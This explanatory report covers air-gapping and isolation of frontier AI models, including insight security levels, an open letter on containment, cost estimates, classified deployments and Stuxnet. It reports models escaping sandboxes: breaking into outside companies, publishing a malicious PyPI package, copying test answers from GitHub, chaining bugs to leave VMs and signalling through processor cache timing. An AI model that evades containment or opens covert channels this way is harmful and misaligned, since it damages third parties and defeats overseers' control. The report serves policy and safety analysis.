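AI assistants can also leak secrets within a company. An assistant that can read the entire codebase may suggest code from a secret project to an employee who has no permission to see that project. A spy on the staff could then learn about several projects while officially working on only one. An air gap around the company does not prevent these internal leaks.

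### Protecting what people know

The report sets out five levels of protection for insights, which build on RAND's five levels for weights and are designed to counter the same classes of attacker.

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | software that detects attacks on important computers, private AI systems for internal tests |
| 2 | sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it, exit procedures for departing staff |
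| 3 | formal compartments, no personal devices or removable drives for AI research |
| 4 | air-gapped networks for work with insights, soundproof rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | complete isolation, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets into groups and letting each person see only those they need for their work. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a spy who gets a job in one should not be able to read the files of another. The company may also plant false information in some documents to trace leaks. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

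Dividing research into compartments could slow it considerably. A researcher who improves a model's design often needs to know how colleagues prepare its data and train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise companies to organise their work so that few people need access to several compartments. It is unclear how a company could do this without missing some improvements that come from combining ideas.

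The experts disagreed most about measures of this kind. Both those who favoured strong security and those who worried about the expense generally accepted that the threat was real and that protection would be expensive, but they differed on whether the benefit was worth the cost. Some specialists in conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most experts with a background in intelligence thought them essential.

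A weakness of the study is that RAND lists only one of its 20 participants as having expertise in AI research, although most of the burden of the higher levels would fall on researchers. The group was well placed to judge how spies might steal an idea, but less so to judge how much the levels would slow research. Like RAND's levels for weights, these levels rest on experts' judgement.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights a company should keep secret. Publishing a method can help outside scientists as well as rivals, and some methods are valuable for only a few weeks before another group discovers them independently. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, keeping its best model in a sealed site while its researchers work in a fairly normal office.

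Departing employees are a problem at every level. A company can interview them, take back their devices and remind them of their confidentiality agreements, but they still remember the methods they worked on. Some may not realise that a technique they used every day is secret.

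## The call to disconnect by default, and what disconnection costs

The SL5 draft and RAND's designs are mainly defences against foreign spies. In an open letter published on 13 October 2026, several hundred scientists urged developers to air-gap AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, at least until experts agree on safe ways to connect them. They wrote it because models under test had been breaking into other organisations' computers.

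Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The number of signatories grew over time. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 from 34 countries, and the Greek technology site Infocom reported 499.

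David Lie, a University of Toronto professor, said fear of models breaking out during tests directly prompted the letter, according to iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic also had this problem. Infocom lists Meta, whose Muse Spark broke into an outside company after a testing mistake, and the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 got around a sandbox and copied test answers from the code-sharing site GitHub.

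### What the signatories want

The letter makes three recommendations, which dpa-AFX reproduces:

1. Organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt containment systems that give a high degree of assurance. They should "initially default to air gapping" these models.
2. Governments and experts should set up an international body to standardise methods of alignment and containment that, unlike an air gap, allow a model some outside access.
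3. Organisations should report security incidents involving containment failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The air gap is therefore a starting point, and the standards body would work out what could replace it. This is milder than a permanent ban on connections, but international bodies can take years to set up, so "initially" could last for several generations of models.

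The reporting rule would be useful even without the air gap, because victims don't always notice a break-in. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real companies. Infocom reports that two of the companies learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. In one case, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed.

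It is less clear which models the signatories want to disconnect. Infocom describes them as models that can find and exploit software flaws, and that description could include products the public already uses. One of the two models that hacked Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released (Fortune, 2026). If developers had to air-gap all such models in deployment, they would have to withdraw them from online customers.

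NDTV presents the demand as applying to testing, and this narrower reading seems more plausible. For models that stay connected, the signatories also want developers to weigh each permission against how unpredictable the model's behaviour is.

The meaning of "air gap" is also uncertain. NDTV takes it to mean physical disconnection, while dpa-AFX's definition also allows logical isolation. OpenAI's offline training roughly fits the looser definition but not Shirey's, and meeting the looser definition is far cheaper.

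According to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, the signatories blame such breaches partly on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" and believe stronger sandboxes and procedures could have prevented them.

On this point they are fairly close to Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but did not sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports LeCun's argument that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. Even if LeCun is right, an air gap could be worth having because it limits the damage from engineering failures.

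A more practical objection is that developers who made basic mistakes should correct them first, and that doing so is cheaper than disconnecting. However, OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face incident did not prevent the September escape.

### Adler: researchers would have to move

Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in October that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean placing research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the security benefits would justify such a heavy burden on a company that did this alone. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports both objections.

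Later that month, OpenAI described its offline training environment, which cut off the models but let staff keep working remotely. This doesn't refute Adler, who was talking about physical separation, but it shows that a developer can get some of the benefit without relocating its researchers. The arrangement does little to stop spies, but that matters less to the signatories, who want to stop models from attacking outsiders.

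Even the SL5 draft would let researchers stay in a city office. But the office would have to meet the same strict rules as the data centre, so they could no longer work from home or on a train.

Adler's doubt about the benefit is harder to assess, but the September escape is probably the best evidence against it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, explains that the model used a badly configured DNS server, a machine that looks up the network address behind a web name. If the cluster had had no physical link to the outside, the same mistake would not have let the model reach beyond it.

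OpenAI and Anthropic also restricted their models before any rule bound their rivals to do the same, so companies will accept some of this burden alone. Both acted after embarrassing incidents, though, and chose measures that didn't change their offices or suppliers. They might not accept a much heavier burden.

### The OpenAI engineer: thousands of people change the environments

The anonymous OpenAI security engineer objected as someone who has to build the barriers, writing on X in September that almost every post drew five to ten comments asking why OpenAI couldn't secure its sandbox or simply disconnect the model. The engineer thought these comments showed how little outsiders understood about training at a frontier developer. Training runs need many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers are constantly building, changing and testing the environments.

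Suppose 2,000 researchers each change one environment a week, and one change in 10,000 accidentally opens a route to the internet. That makes about 100,000 changes and ten openings a year. These numbers are invented, but any organisation that makes that many changes will make some mistakes, and a capable model may find them before the staff do.

This is a good argument against relying on sandboxes but a weaker one against an air gap, since none of the ten mistakes lets a model out if the network has no outside link. The engineer's other point, that training needs outside resources, does count against an air gap, because somebody would have to bring them all in.

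OpenAI's switch to stored web pages suggests that this second difficulty is less serious than it sounds, though nobody outside the company knows yet whether models learn as well this way. Infocom calls that an open question in its article on the new policy.

Building a reliable sandbox proved as hard as the engineer had claimed. When OpenAI set teams of its own models against the new defences, some combined several bugs to escape from the small virtual machines OpenAI uses as sandboxes. Others sent signals between tasks that were supposed to be separate. According to ETV Bharat, one agent changed data in the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and another measured how long the data took to load. An air gap around the building would not stop two agents inside it from communicating this way.

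OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel and to Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's Moby, three open-source projects for isolating software. Constantin reports that the company expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. Still, it resumed frontier training behind stronger barriers within two weeks. The engineer's description of the problem as hard but "tractable" seems about right.

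### What a developer would have to pay for

There is no public estimate of what an air-gapped AI developer would cost, but companies have published a few figures, and simple assumptions can turn some of them into rough costs. The calculations below are illustrative, and all chip costs assume a rental price of $2.50 an hour.

| Illustration | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in one secure room at all times | 2 × 168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each | 8.4 full-time staff |
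| 50,000 extra chips for 60 days | 50,000 × 1,440 hours × $2.50 | $180 million |
| The same 50,000 chips all year | 50,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.50 | about $1.1 billion |
| 100,000 chips idle for 11 days | 100,000 × 264 hours × $2.50 | $66 million |

Secure rooms cost money to staff as well as to build. The SL5 draft's two-person rule adds little cost in an office during the day, since researchers are there anyway, but a data hall needs two people around the clock. Allowing for holidays and illness, that means about ten salaries per room.

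Besides requiring interviews and background checks, vetting limits whom the company can hire. Thiergart warned in 2025 that companies might be unable to replace some of their foreign staff. A developer that excluded everyone it couldn't vet properly might lose people it needs to build the model.

Local copies of software and data are probably the cheapest item because storage is inexpensive, but keeping them current takes more work. A researcher who wants a software library released this morning has to wait while someone downloads, screens and carries in that library and every other library it depends on.

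Security patches arrive late for the same reason. The delay matters less when outside attackers can't reach the machines, but a model inside the network can. Anyone who reads a published patch, such as one of OpenAI's open-source repairs, can work out where the flaw was. A cluster that gets the patch a month late has a publicly documented flaw for that month, and the model may be able to read about it if the saved web pages are recent enough.

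Hardware repairs also become slower. A manufacturer's engineers can often diagnose a fault remotely on a connected network, but on an isolated one they have to travel to the site and work under escort, or guide the developer's staff without seeing the machine. Hardware fails frequently in large clusters, so the developer would need its own technicians and a good stock of spare parts at every site.

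A developer with an air gap also can't easily rent more machines when it needs them, because it would first have to secure the provider's building, vet the people who work there and bring in the software. Otherwise it has to keep enough chips year-round for its busiest two months. In the table, that raises the cost of 50,000 extra chips from $180 million to about $1.1 billion. The real difference would be smaller, because researchers would find some use for the chips in the other ten months.

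Disconnection would also make outside testing harder. Two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration lifted its block on American developers giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access to models. If those models were air-gapped, the institute would have to send testers to the site or receive its own copy of the weights, which someone would then have to guard.

Slower experiments could easily cost more than everything else, but their cost is the hardest to estimate. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of US government secrecy programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. A one-day delay for each new piece of code might be tolerable in a training run that lasts months, but it would be very disruptive for a researcher who tries twenty small ideas in an afternoon.

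### What OpenAI has said about delay

OpenAI is the only developer to have described the cost of such measures at the frontier in any detail, but it has given no total. In August, it said that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Staff could still reach the machines remotely, so a physical air gap would presumably have cost more.

In November, OpenAI wrote that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases". These requirements include safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment, which could delay a developer just as much without any isolation. The statement therefore doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from isolation.

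A developer would pay for monitoring whether or not its models had internet access, so that expense should be counted separately from the cost of disconnection. OpenAI's monitoring costs roughly 20% as much as the inference it covers. At that rate, a developer that spent $100 million on inference that needed monitoring would pay roughly another $20 million for the monitors. The 20% is a share of monitored inference only, so OpenAI's whole computing budget would also include the computation that adjusts a model's weights in training and any inference that it does not monitor.

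Testing the barriers may be surprisingly cheap. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens to attack its own defences. The upper end of RAND's estimate for a 2023 model is half a cent per thousand tokens, which would put the cost of 500 billion tokens at $2.5 million. Today's strongest models may cost considerably more to run, but even ten times that price would be $25 million.

### Eleven idle days

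OpenAI paused its frontier training for 11 days in September. It has not said how many chips this affected. If 100,000 chips costing $2.50 an hour each had sat completely idle, the loss would have been $66 million.

Actual prices depend on the chip, the contract length and how scarce chips are. Each extra dollar an hour adds $26.4 million, so the same pause would cost about $106 million at $4 and $132 million at $5. A developer that owns its chips pays no rent, but it loses 11 days of the few years that the chips are worth using.

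A developer would not leave all the chips idle. During the August pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations. Chips that can't be used for frontier training could also serve customers or run older models. If half of the 100,000 chips had done equally valuable work, the loss at $2.50 per chip-hour would have fallen to $33 million.

Either amount is small for a company with more than $730 billion in commitments to cloud and chip suppliers. OpenAI paused because its isolation had failed, and a developer with an air gap might have avoided the loss, so the $66 million belongs with the costs of staying connected rather than the costs of disconnecting. The pauses of July and August are a better example of what isolation costs, since OpenAI used them to build stronger barriers.

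### When rivals stay connected

A developer that disconnects its models bears the burden itself, but many of the benefits go to other people. The owners of Hugging Face, of an Australian government website and of the 15 systems that installed Claude's malicious package would all have been better off if the models had had no route to them. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore probably isolate its models less than would be best for everyone. This is somewhat less true of protection against weight theft, because the developer itself loses a valuable asset if the weights are stolen.

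How much a developer loses by falling behind depends on how long the delay lasts. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as in RAND's report on algorithmic insights, losing 11 days of progress is equivalent to needing about 3% more computing power than a rival, which is easy to make up by renting a few more machines.

A permanent slowdown is more serious. If an air gap made research 20% slower, the developer would lose 73 days of progress in a year and need about 23% more computing power to keep up. The shortfall would grow every year, and the developer couldn't make it up simply by renting more machines. The 20% is an assumption, since no frontier developer has tried this. Progress may also be faster now than in the years RAND studied, which would make the loss larger.

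Small organisations would find the fixed costs hardest to bear. RAND's figure of about 100 security staff for SL4 equals 2% of Anthropic's staff, but half the staff of a 200-person company. The letter covers anyone who tests a cyber-capable model, which could include university groups and small security companies that use these models to find flaws and help repair them. A strict air gap might leave such work to a few rich developers.

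A common rule would reduce the competitive penalty, because every developer would face a similar delay. Some people in the industry seem to want something like this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune in July that signatories of an earlier letter about the pace of AI development did not want a pause. He said the companies want the option to slow down at some point, with third-party support when they do.

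So far, governments have offered little of that support. A month before the scientists' letter, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. The Trump administration opposes binding rules that could hinder innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, thinks the EU's AI Act already deals adequately with rogue AI systems. iXBT reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has been discussing an international council on technological stability. That is closer to what the signatories want.

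Governments could also compensate developers for part of the burden of isolation instead of just imposing it. Thiergart has suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a high level of security. For a company that is short of power and waiting for permits, this might offset some of the delay that isolation causes. It would help much less with slower experiments, because cheaper electricity doesn't speed them up.

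Any common rule would also need inspectors, since each company would have a reason to keep a secret connection open while its rivals disconnected. A strict air gap is easier to inspect than OpenAI's kind of isolation, because an inspector can trace the cables that leave a building, while a company can change its firewall settings soon after an inspection. Hidden wireless equipment would be harder to find than cables.

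Inspections would have to cover China too. Moonshot's model got around its sandbox much as the American models had, but a rule that applied only in the United States would let Moonshot stay connected. American developers would then bear the burden of disconnecting, while the public would still be exposed to some of the models that prompted the letter.

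## Classified networks: AI models at intelligence agencies and Los Alamos

US intelligence agencies, armed forces and nuclear weapons laboratories already run frontier models on classified networks, which governments reserve for secret information and keep disconnected from the internet.

### GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies

In May 2024 Microsoft began running OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a part of its cloud cut off from the internet. Manson (2024) reports in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to operate this way. The CIA had launched a service similar to ChatGPT a year earlier, but only for unclassified work.

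The project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief who led the team, said they weren't sure how to do the work when they started. Only the US government can access the network the model runs on. In theory, about 10,000 people could use the model.

A cloud provider builds an isolated region by installing what is essentially a second copy of its cloud in a separate building. An ordinary region relies on services elsewhere to check logins, manage encryption keys and deliver software updates, so an isolated one needs its own version of each. Google's air-gapped cloud gets updates from hand-carried drives, and Microsoft presumably had to bring GPT-4 into its isolated cloud in a similar way.

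People who work with secret systems need security clearances, and so does their employer, so the provider can't simply send its usual technicians to run the region. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret clearance for its facilities.

The big cloud providers set up buildings and cleared staff for classified work years ago, and an AI developer can use them. Amazon, for example, has a Top Secret region. Oracle has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers and supports work up to Top Secret, according to *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026).

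Microsoft's copy of GPT-4 could not learn from what analysts typed, because answering questions doesn't change a model's weights. It could read a secret file that an analyst gave it and use the contents in its answer, but the next conversation started from the same weights.

Chappell's reason for this design was that a model trained on analysts' questions might later reveal them. Intelligence agencies also keep secrets from their own staff, and a model that had learned from a file about one operation might have repeated the contents to an analyst who was not allowed to know about that operation.

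A static model removes this risk only for the weights. The software around the model may still store questions and answers, and its administrators may be able to read them. The model's knowledge also stops at the date of its training data, so an analyst who asks about last week's events has to supply documents about them.

### Weights in locked briefcases

OpenAI made an agreement with the US national laboratories in January 2025. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company promised to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Los Alamos shares the machine with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore.

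That May, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model. The journalist Joshua Keating, who visited the lab in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

This is a transfer across an air gap in Shirey's sense, because people carried the data. Moving a model this way is quite practical. OpenAI hasn't published o3's size, but a single 15-terabyte drive could hold several trillion weights. The delivery also meant that OpenAI had to rely on the lab to guard a copy of one of the company's most valuable models.

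Scientists at all three laboratories can use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Livermore is in California, so the laboratories' classified network has to cover long distances. The network in the SL5 draft may have to as well.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado had moved to a classified network earlier in the year and was running o3 there. Vox dates the move to August. The lab had planned the move from the start. Before then, researchers used Venado to study subjects such as materials science, disease treatment and power grid resilience.

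Venado now serves national security research, including work on how plutonium ages and on protection against biological threats. The plutonium research matters because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992 and has to judge by other means whether its old ones still work. Officials also mention analysing diagnostic data and planning experiments. It is hard to tell how much of this work o3 does, because Venado also runs conventional simulations.

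Demand for the model was overwhelming. Gary Grider, who is in charge of the lab's supercomputers, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". The lab keeps some nuclear data off any network that users can reach, on magnetic tapes that a robotic system fetches and reads. Access to the classified network therefore didn't give Venado's users or the model all of the lab's secrets.

OpenAI kept an advisory role. It promised a "careful and selective review" of uses in nuclear security and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety. It didn't explain what would happen if the lab and OpenAI's researchers disagreed about a use.

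### Supercomputers that change sides

Venado's move followed a long-standing practice at the weapons laboratories, which often let scientists use a new supercomputer for open research before switching it to classified work. Livermore's Sequoia is an earlier example. Researchers there ran record simulations on all 1,572,864 of its cores, and *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* reports that it later switched to research on the nuclear stockpile.

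El Capitan, also at Livermore, is a much bigger machine. The government signed the $600 million contract for it in August 2019, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). It went online in 2024 and was still in testing at its official dedication on 9 January 2025. Livermore Vine (2025) reported that the lab expected to put it fully into classified service that March, more than five years after the contract was signed.

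Starting with open work probably makes faults easier to find. The manufacturer's engineers can work on the machine without clearances or escorts, and outside scientists can try demanding programs on it. After the switch to classified work, returning to open work would be difficult, because the lab would have to show that no secrets remained in the machine's memory or storage.

Moving a machine to a classified network cuts off everyone without a clearance. Venado's move interrupted several ongoing scientific projects. Livermore reduced this problem by buying a separate machine, Tuolumne, for open science. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) describes Tuolumne as similar in design to El Capitan and housed in the same data centre. The two can share the space because the laboratory keeps them on separate networks.

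Tuolumne is about a tenth as fast as its sibling, El Capitan. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* gives its peak speed as about 289 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), compared with 2,790 for El Capitan. At El Capitan's price per petaflop, Tuolumne would cost roughly $60 million, though the real price may have been different.

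Los Alamos has chosen a similar solution. When Keating visited, the lab was planning two new machines designed for AI for the summer of 2026, Mission for weapons research and Vision for science that is more open. Having two machines lets both kinds of research continue at the same time, but work can't easily be moved from a busy machine to idle chips on the other.

### From one model to many

Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024, according to Scientific American. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, through other companies' platforms, including Maven, a military AI system from the software company Palantir. For a time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run in the Pentagon's classified systems.

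In February 2026 the government barred Anthropic from federal work after the company refused to drop two limits from its contract. Other developers soon took its place. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon would deploy AI on its classified networks, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reports. Oracle joined them within days.

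The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 on the scale the Pentagon uses to grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of their data. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive but unclassified work. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the machines that models run on. The Pentagon can therefore add models to secure clouds it already uses.

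Nvidia is providing its open Nemotron models, which the military can inspect and modify. Open models suit classified networks in some ways, because the developer has already published the weights and doesn't need to protect them, and the customer can repair or adapt the model without cleared staff from the developer. But a customer who modifies the model also takes over responsibility for testing it.

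By September 2026 the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work, and all of its work on Maven, away from Anthropic, Pentagon research chief Emil Michael said in an interview (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his account is weak evidence about which model is best, but it does show that classified users now have a choice of frontier models.

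### Updates, staff and results

A model on a classified network is often older than the one the public uses. When Microsoft's service went live, GPT-4 had been publicly available for more than a year, and the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit the system. Los Alamos received o3 sooner, within weeks of its public release, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the lab announced in late August that o3 was running on its classified network.

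A customer on the internet can sometimes switch to a newer or better model by changing one line of code. On a classified network, somebody has to bring in the new model, approve it, connect it to the programs that used the old one, and check that they still work. The Pentagon had a strong political reason to remove Claude quickly, but about a tenth of the work still depended on it more than six months later. Contracts and other ordinary business matters probably caused some of that delay.

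Michael now thinks it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes so often. Approving several models in advance makes it easier to drop one, but staff then have to import and test updates for each.

Clearances also slow troubleshooting. If a model behaves strangely, the person at the developer who understands it best may not be allowed to see what happened. The customer could send out a version of the problem rewritten without secrets, but that version may not reproduce the fault. OpenAI's agreements provide for cleared engineers and researchers, which should help if there are enough of them.

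Government AI can be slow for reasons other than isolation. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, which did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. GenAI.mil has these restrictions without an air gap, so removing the air gap from a classified network wouldn't necessarily remove similar restrictions there.

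Moving results off a classified network is slow by design. Staff normally treat anything produced there as secret until an authorised person has reviewed it. Before a scientist can publish a graph made on Venado, for example, a reviewer has to check the graph and the file that contains it, and someone then has to transfer the approved copy. Even the Los Alamos press release about o3 carries the kind of reference number that the lab gives to documents approved for public release.

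Language models make this review harder. An answer may combine facts from dozens of secret files, and the person who asked may not know which ones. Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret together. A reviewer could judge an answer more easily if the model listed its sources, but would still have to check that the list was complete.

### What the customer gains in privacy

The main attraction for the customer is that questions stay inside the network. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argues that models in an ordinary cloud are risky for defence work because the provider can see everything its clients ask. It cites Samsung, whose secret source code leaked through ChatGPT, and recommends air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure.

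Their argument is convincing when applied to the developer. If OpenAI can't connect to the network, it can't collect an analyst's questions or lose them to a hacker who breaks into its own systems. If a cloud provider's staff operate the isolated region, the customer still has to trust them, but Los Alamos avoids this by running Venado itself.

The customer also gains protection against interference. The Pentagon argued in a March 2026 court filing that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, as Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit* reports. Anthropic replied in April that it had no way to do so. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company says it cannot see a deployed model and has no "kill switch". Newsday (2026) reports that this claim was specifically about classified military networks.

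The government later backed away from its argument. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to its technology once it is deployed in a national security system. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but a separate case continued in Washington.

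A developer could still hide a defect in a model before delivering it. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deployment. Testing is a sensible precaution, but it could miss the kind of backdoor that worries Thiergart and colleagues.

### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic's lack of access helped it in court, but it also means the company can't enforce its own rules. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a much more limited monitor. It gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

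The court described the remaining limits on use as purely contractual. Anthropic's contract allowed the military more than the company allows ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. If someone at the Pentagon had broken these limits, Anthropic could have learned of it only from the government, another contractor or the press.

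Google employees raised the same problem in April 2026, while the company was negotiating its own classified agreement. More than 580 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse such work. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google could not monitor or limit the use of its AI on an air-gapped network, so harmful uses might happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

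Citizen Digital's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* quotes one of the appeal's organisers calling classified work "by definition opaque". Google signed an agreement despite the appeal.

OpenAI thinks a developer can keep some control. Its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon sets three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it can "independently verify" that the military respects these limits. It deploys its models only in the cloud, runs its own safety software there, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and has employees with security clearances working with the government.

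Google's employees and OpenAI may both be partly right. A developer can't watch an isolated network from its own offices, but it can put monitoring software and cleared staff inside if the customer agrees. OpenAI's approach should catch more misuse than a contract alone. It may also make the customer's data less private, because some of the developer's employees may need to see suspicious questions to judge them.

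How well this works depends on details that outsiders can't check. OpenAI's staff need enough context to tell a forbidden use from a permitted one. A request to summarise a thousand phone records may look the same whether the people in them are foreign soldiers or American protesters. Cleared employees who notice a problem also can't freely describe it to colleagues without clearances, who may include the people responsible for the company's policy.

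OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke its terms, but it would first have to learn of the breach. The company also decided not to put its models on edge devices, which are hardware outside the cloud, such as a drone's own computer. This limit seems easier to enforce than the others because nobody has to interpret a secret conversation. As long as the weights stay in the cloud, a drone that has lost its connection can't run them.

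Developers also lose information about how their models fail. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own test records, but it can't search records on a classified network in the same way. If a model there worked around a restriction, the customer might notice and keep the incident secret. The developer might then release its next model with the same fault.

### Models trained elsewhere

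In almost all of these cases, the isolation begins after the developer has finished the model. OpenAI brought o3's weights to Los Alamos in briefcases, and Microsoft put an existing GPT-4 model on its isolated cloud. As with RAND's sealed inference site, a spy could have stolen either model before it arrived, and anything harmful that o3 had learned in training would have come to the lab with the weights.

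Some AI development does happen inside classified networks. Vox reports that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now used to train AI that helps Los Alamos check its weapons. The military could also train an open model such as Nemotron further on secret documents. Both kinds of work need isolation because of the data the customer adds, even if the original model is public.

Training a frontier model from scratch would require a much larger machine than Venado, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and AI chips. That is enough to run o3 for scientists at three laboratories, but frontier developers train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more.

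## Industrial plants: Natanz, Davis-Besse and one-way links

Industrial plants isolate their networks mostly to keep outsiders from sending commands to machines that could break down or hurt people, whereas intelligence agencies do it mainly to keep secrets in. Malware has got into such plants anyway, and two cases at nuclear sites are particularly well documented.

### Natanz

At Natanz, Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, cylinders that spin at supersonic speed to concentrate the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. The small industrial computers that controlled the centrifuges had no internet connection, but malware now known as Stuxnet reached them anyway.

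Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, so an engineer or a supplier may have carried it into Natanz without knowing. Nobody has officially confirmed who did. Security companies discovered the malware in 2010, after it had spread to computers far outside Iran. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

The Christian Science Monitor reports that international inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, the most until then. By February 2010 Iran had taken about 1,000 of them out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) gave an early estimate of the damage in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, written for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. They inferred from the replacement of about 1,000 machines that these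 had broken, and thought Stuxnet could have been the cause.

This is an inference from the inspectors' counts, and Iran's centrifuges often broke on their own. Albright and colleagues suspected a cause beyond ordinary breakage because the losses were higher than they expected.

Stuxnet's code gives their estimate some support. Iran connected this type of centrifuge in groups of 164, known as cascades. Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) points out that part of Stuxnet worked on a table of 984 entries, which is six times 164. Albright and colleagues had counted six damaged cascades. The match is good evidence of what Stuxnet was designed to target, but weaker evidence of how many centrifuges it destroyed, because the code would be the same if the attack had failed.

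In a February 2011 update, the institute called the effect of the attack "significant" because Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expected expansion and used up spare centrifuges, Dawn reports. But it also found that Stuxnet had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, according to Iran Times.

The update estimated that about 1,000 other centrifuges had broken in routine operation, so some of the losses blamed on Stuxnet may have had other causes. But the institute thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of these machines in total. With 9,000 deployed and about 2,000 lost, that would have left enough for only 1,000 to 4,000 more, so each loss mattered.

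The air gap may have limited the damage. Attackers who can't connect to a machine have to decide beforehand what their malware will do, and they can't easily adjust it when the operators respond. Iran shut down many centrifuges and took other steps that probably prevented further losses. But the gap couldn't keep the malware out, because a plant needs people to program and repair its controllers, and those people bring in drives, laptops and software.

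### Davis-Besse

The second plant, the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, was hit by accident. Slammer was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It infected servers running a Microsoft database program and sent copies of itself to random internet addresses. On 25 January 2003 it got into the plant's network and created so much traffic that the computers could no longer communicate.

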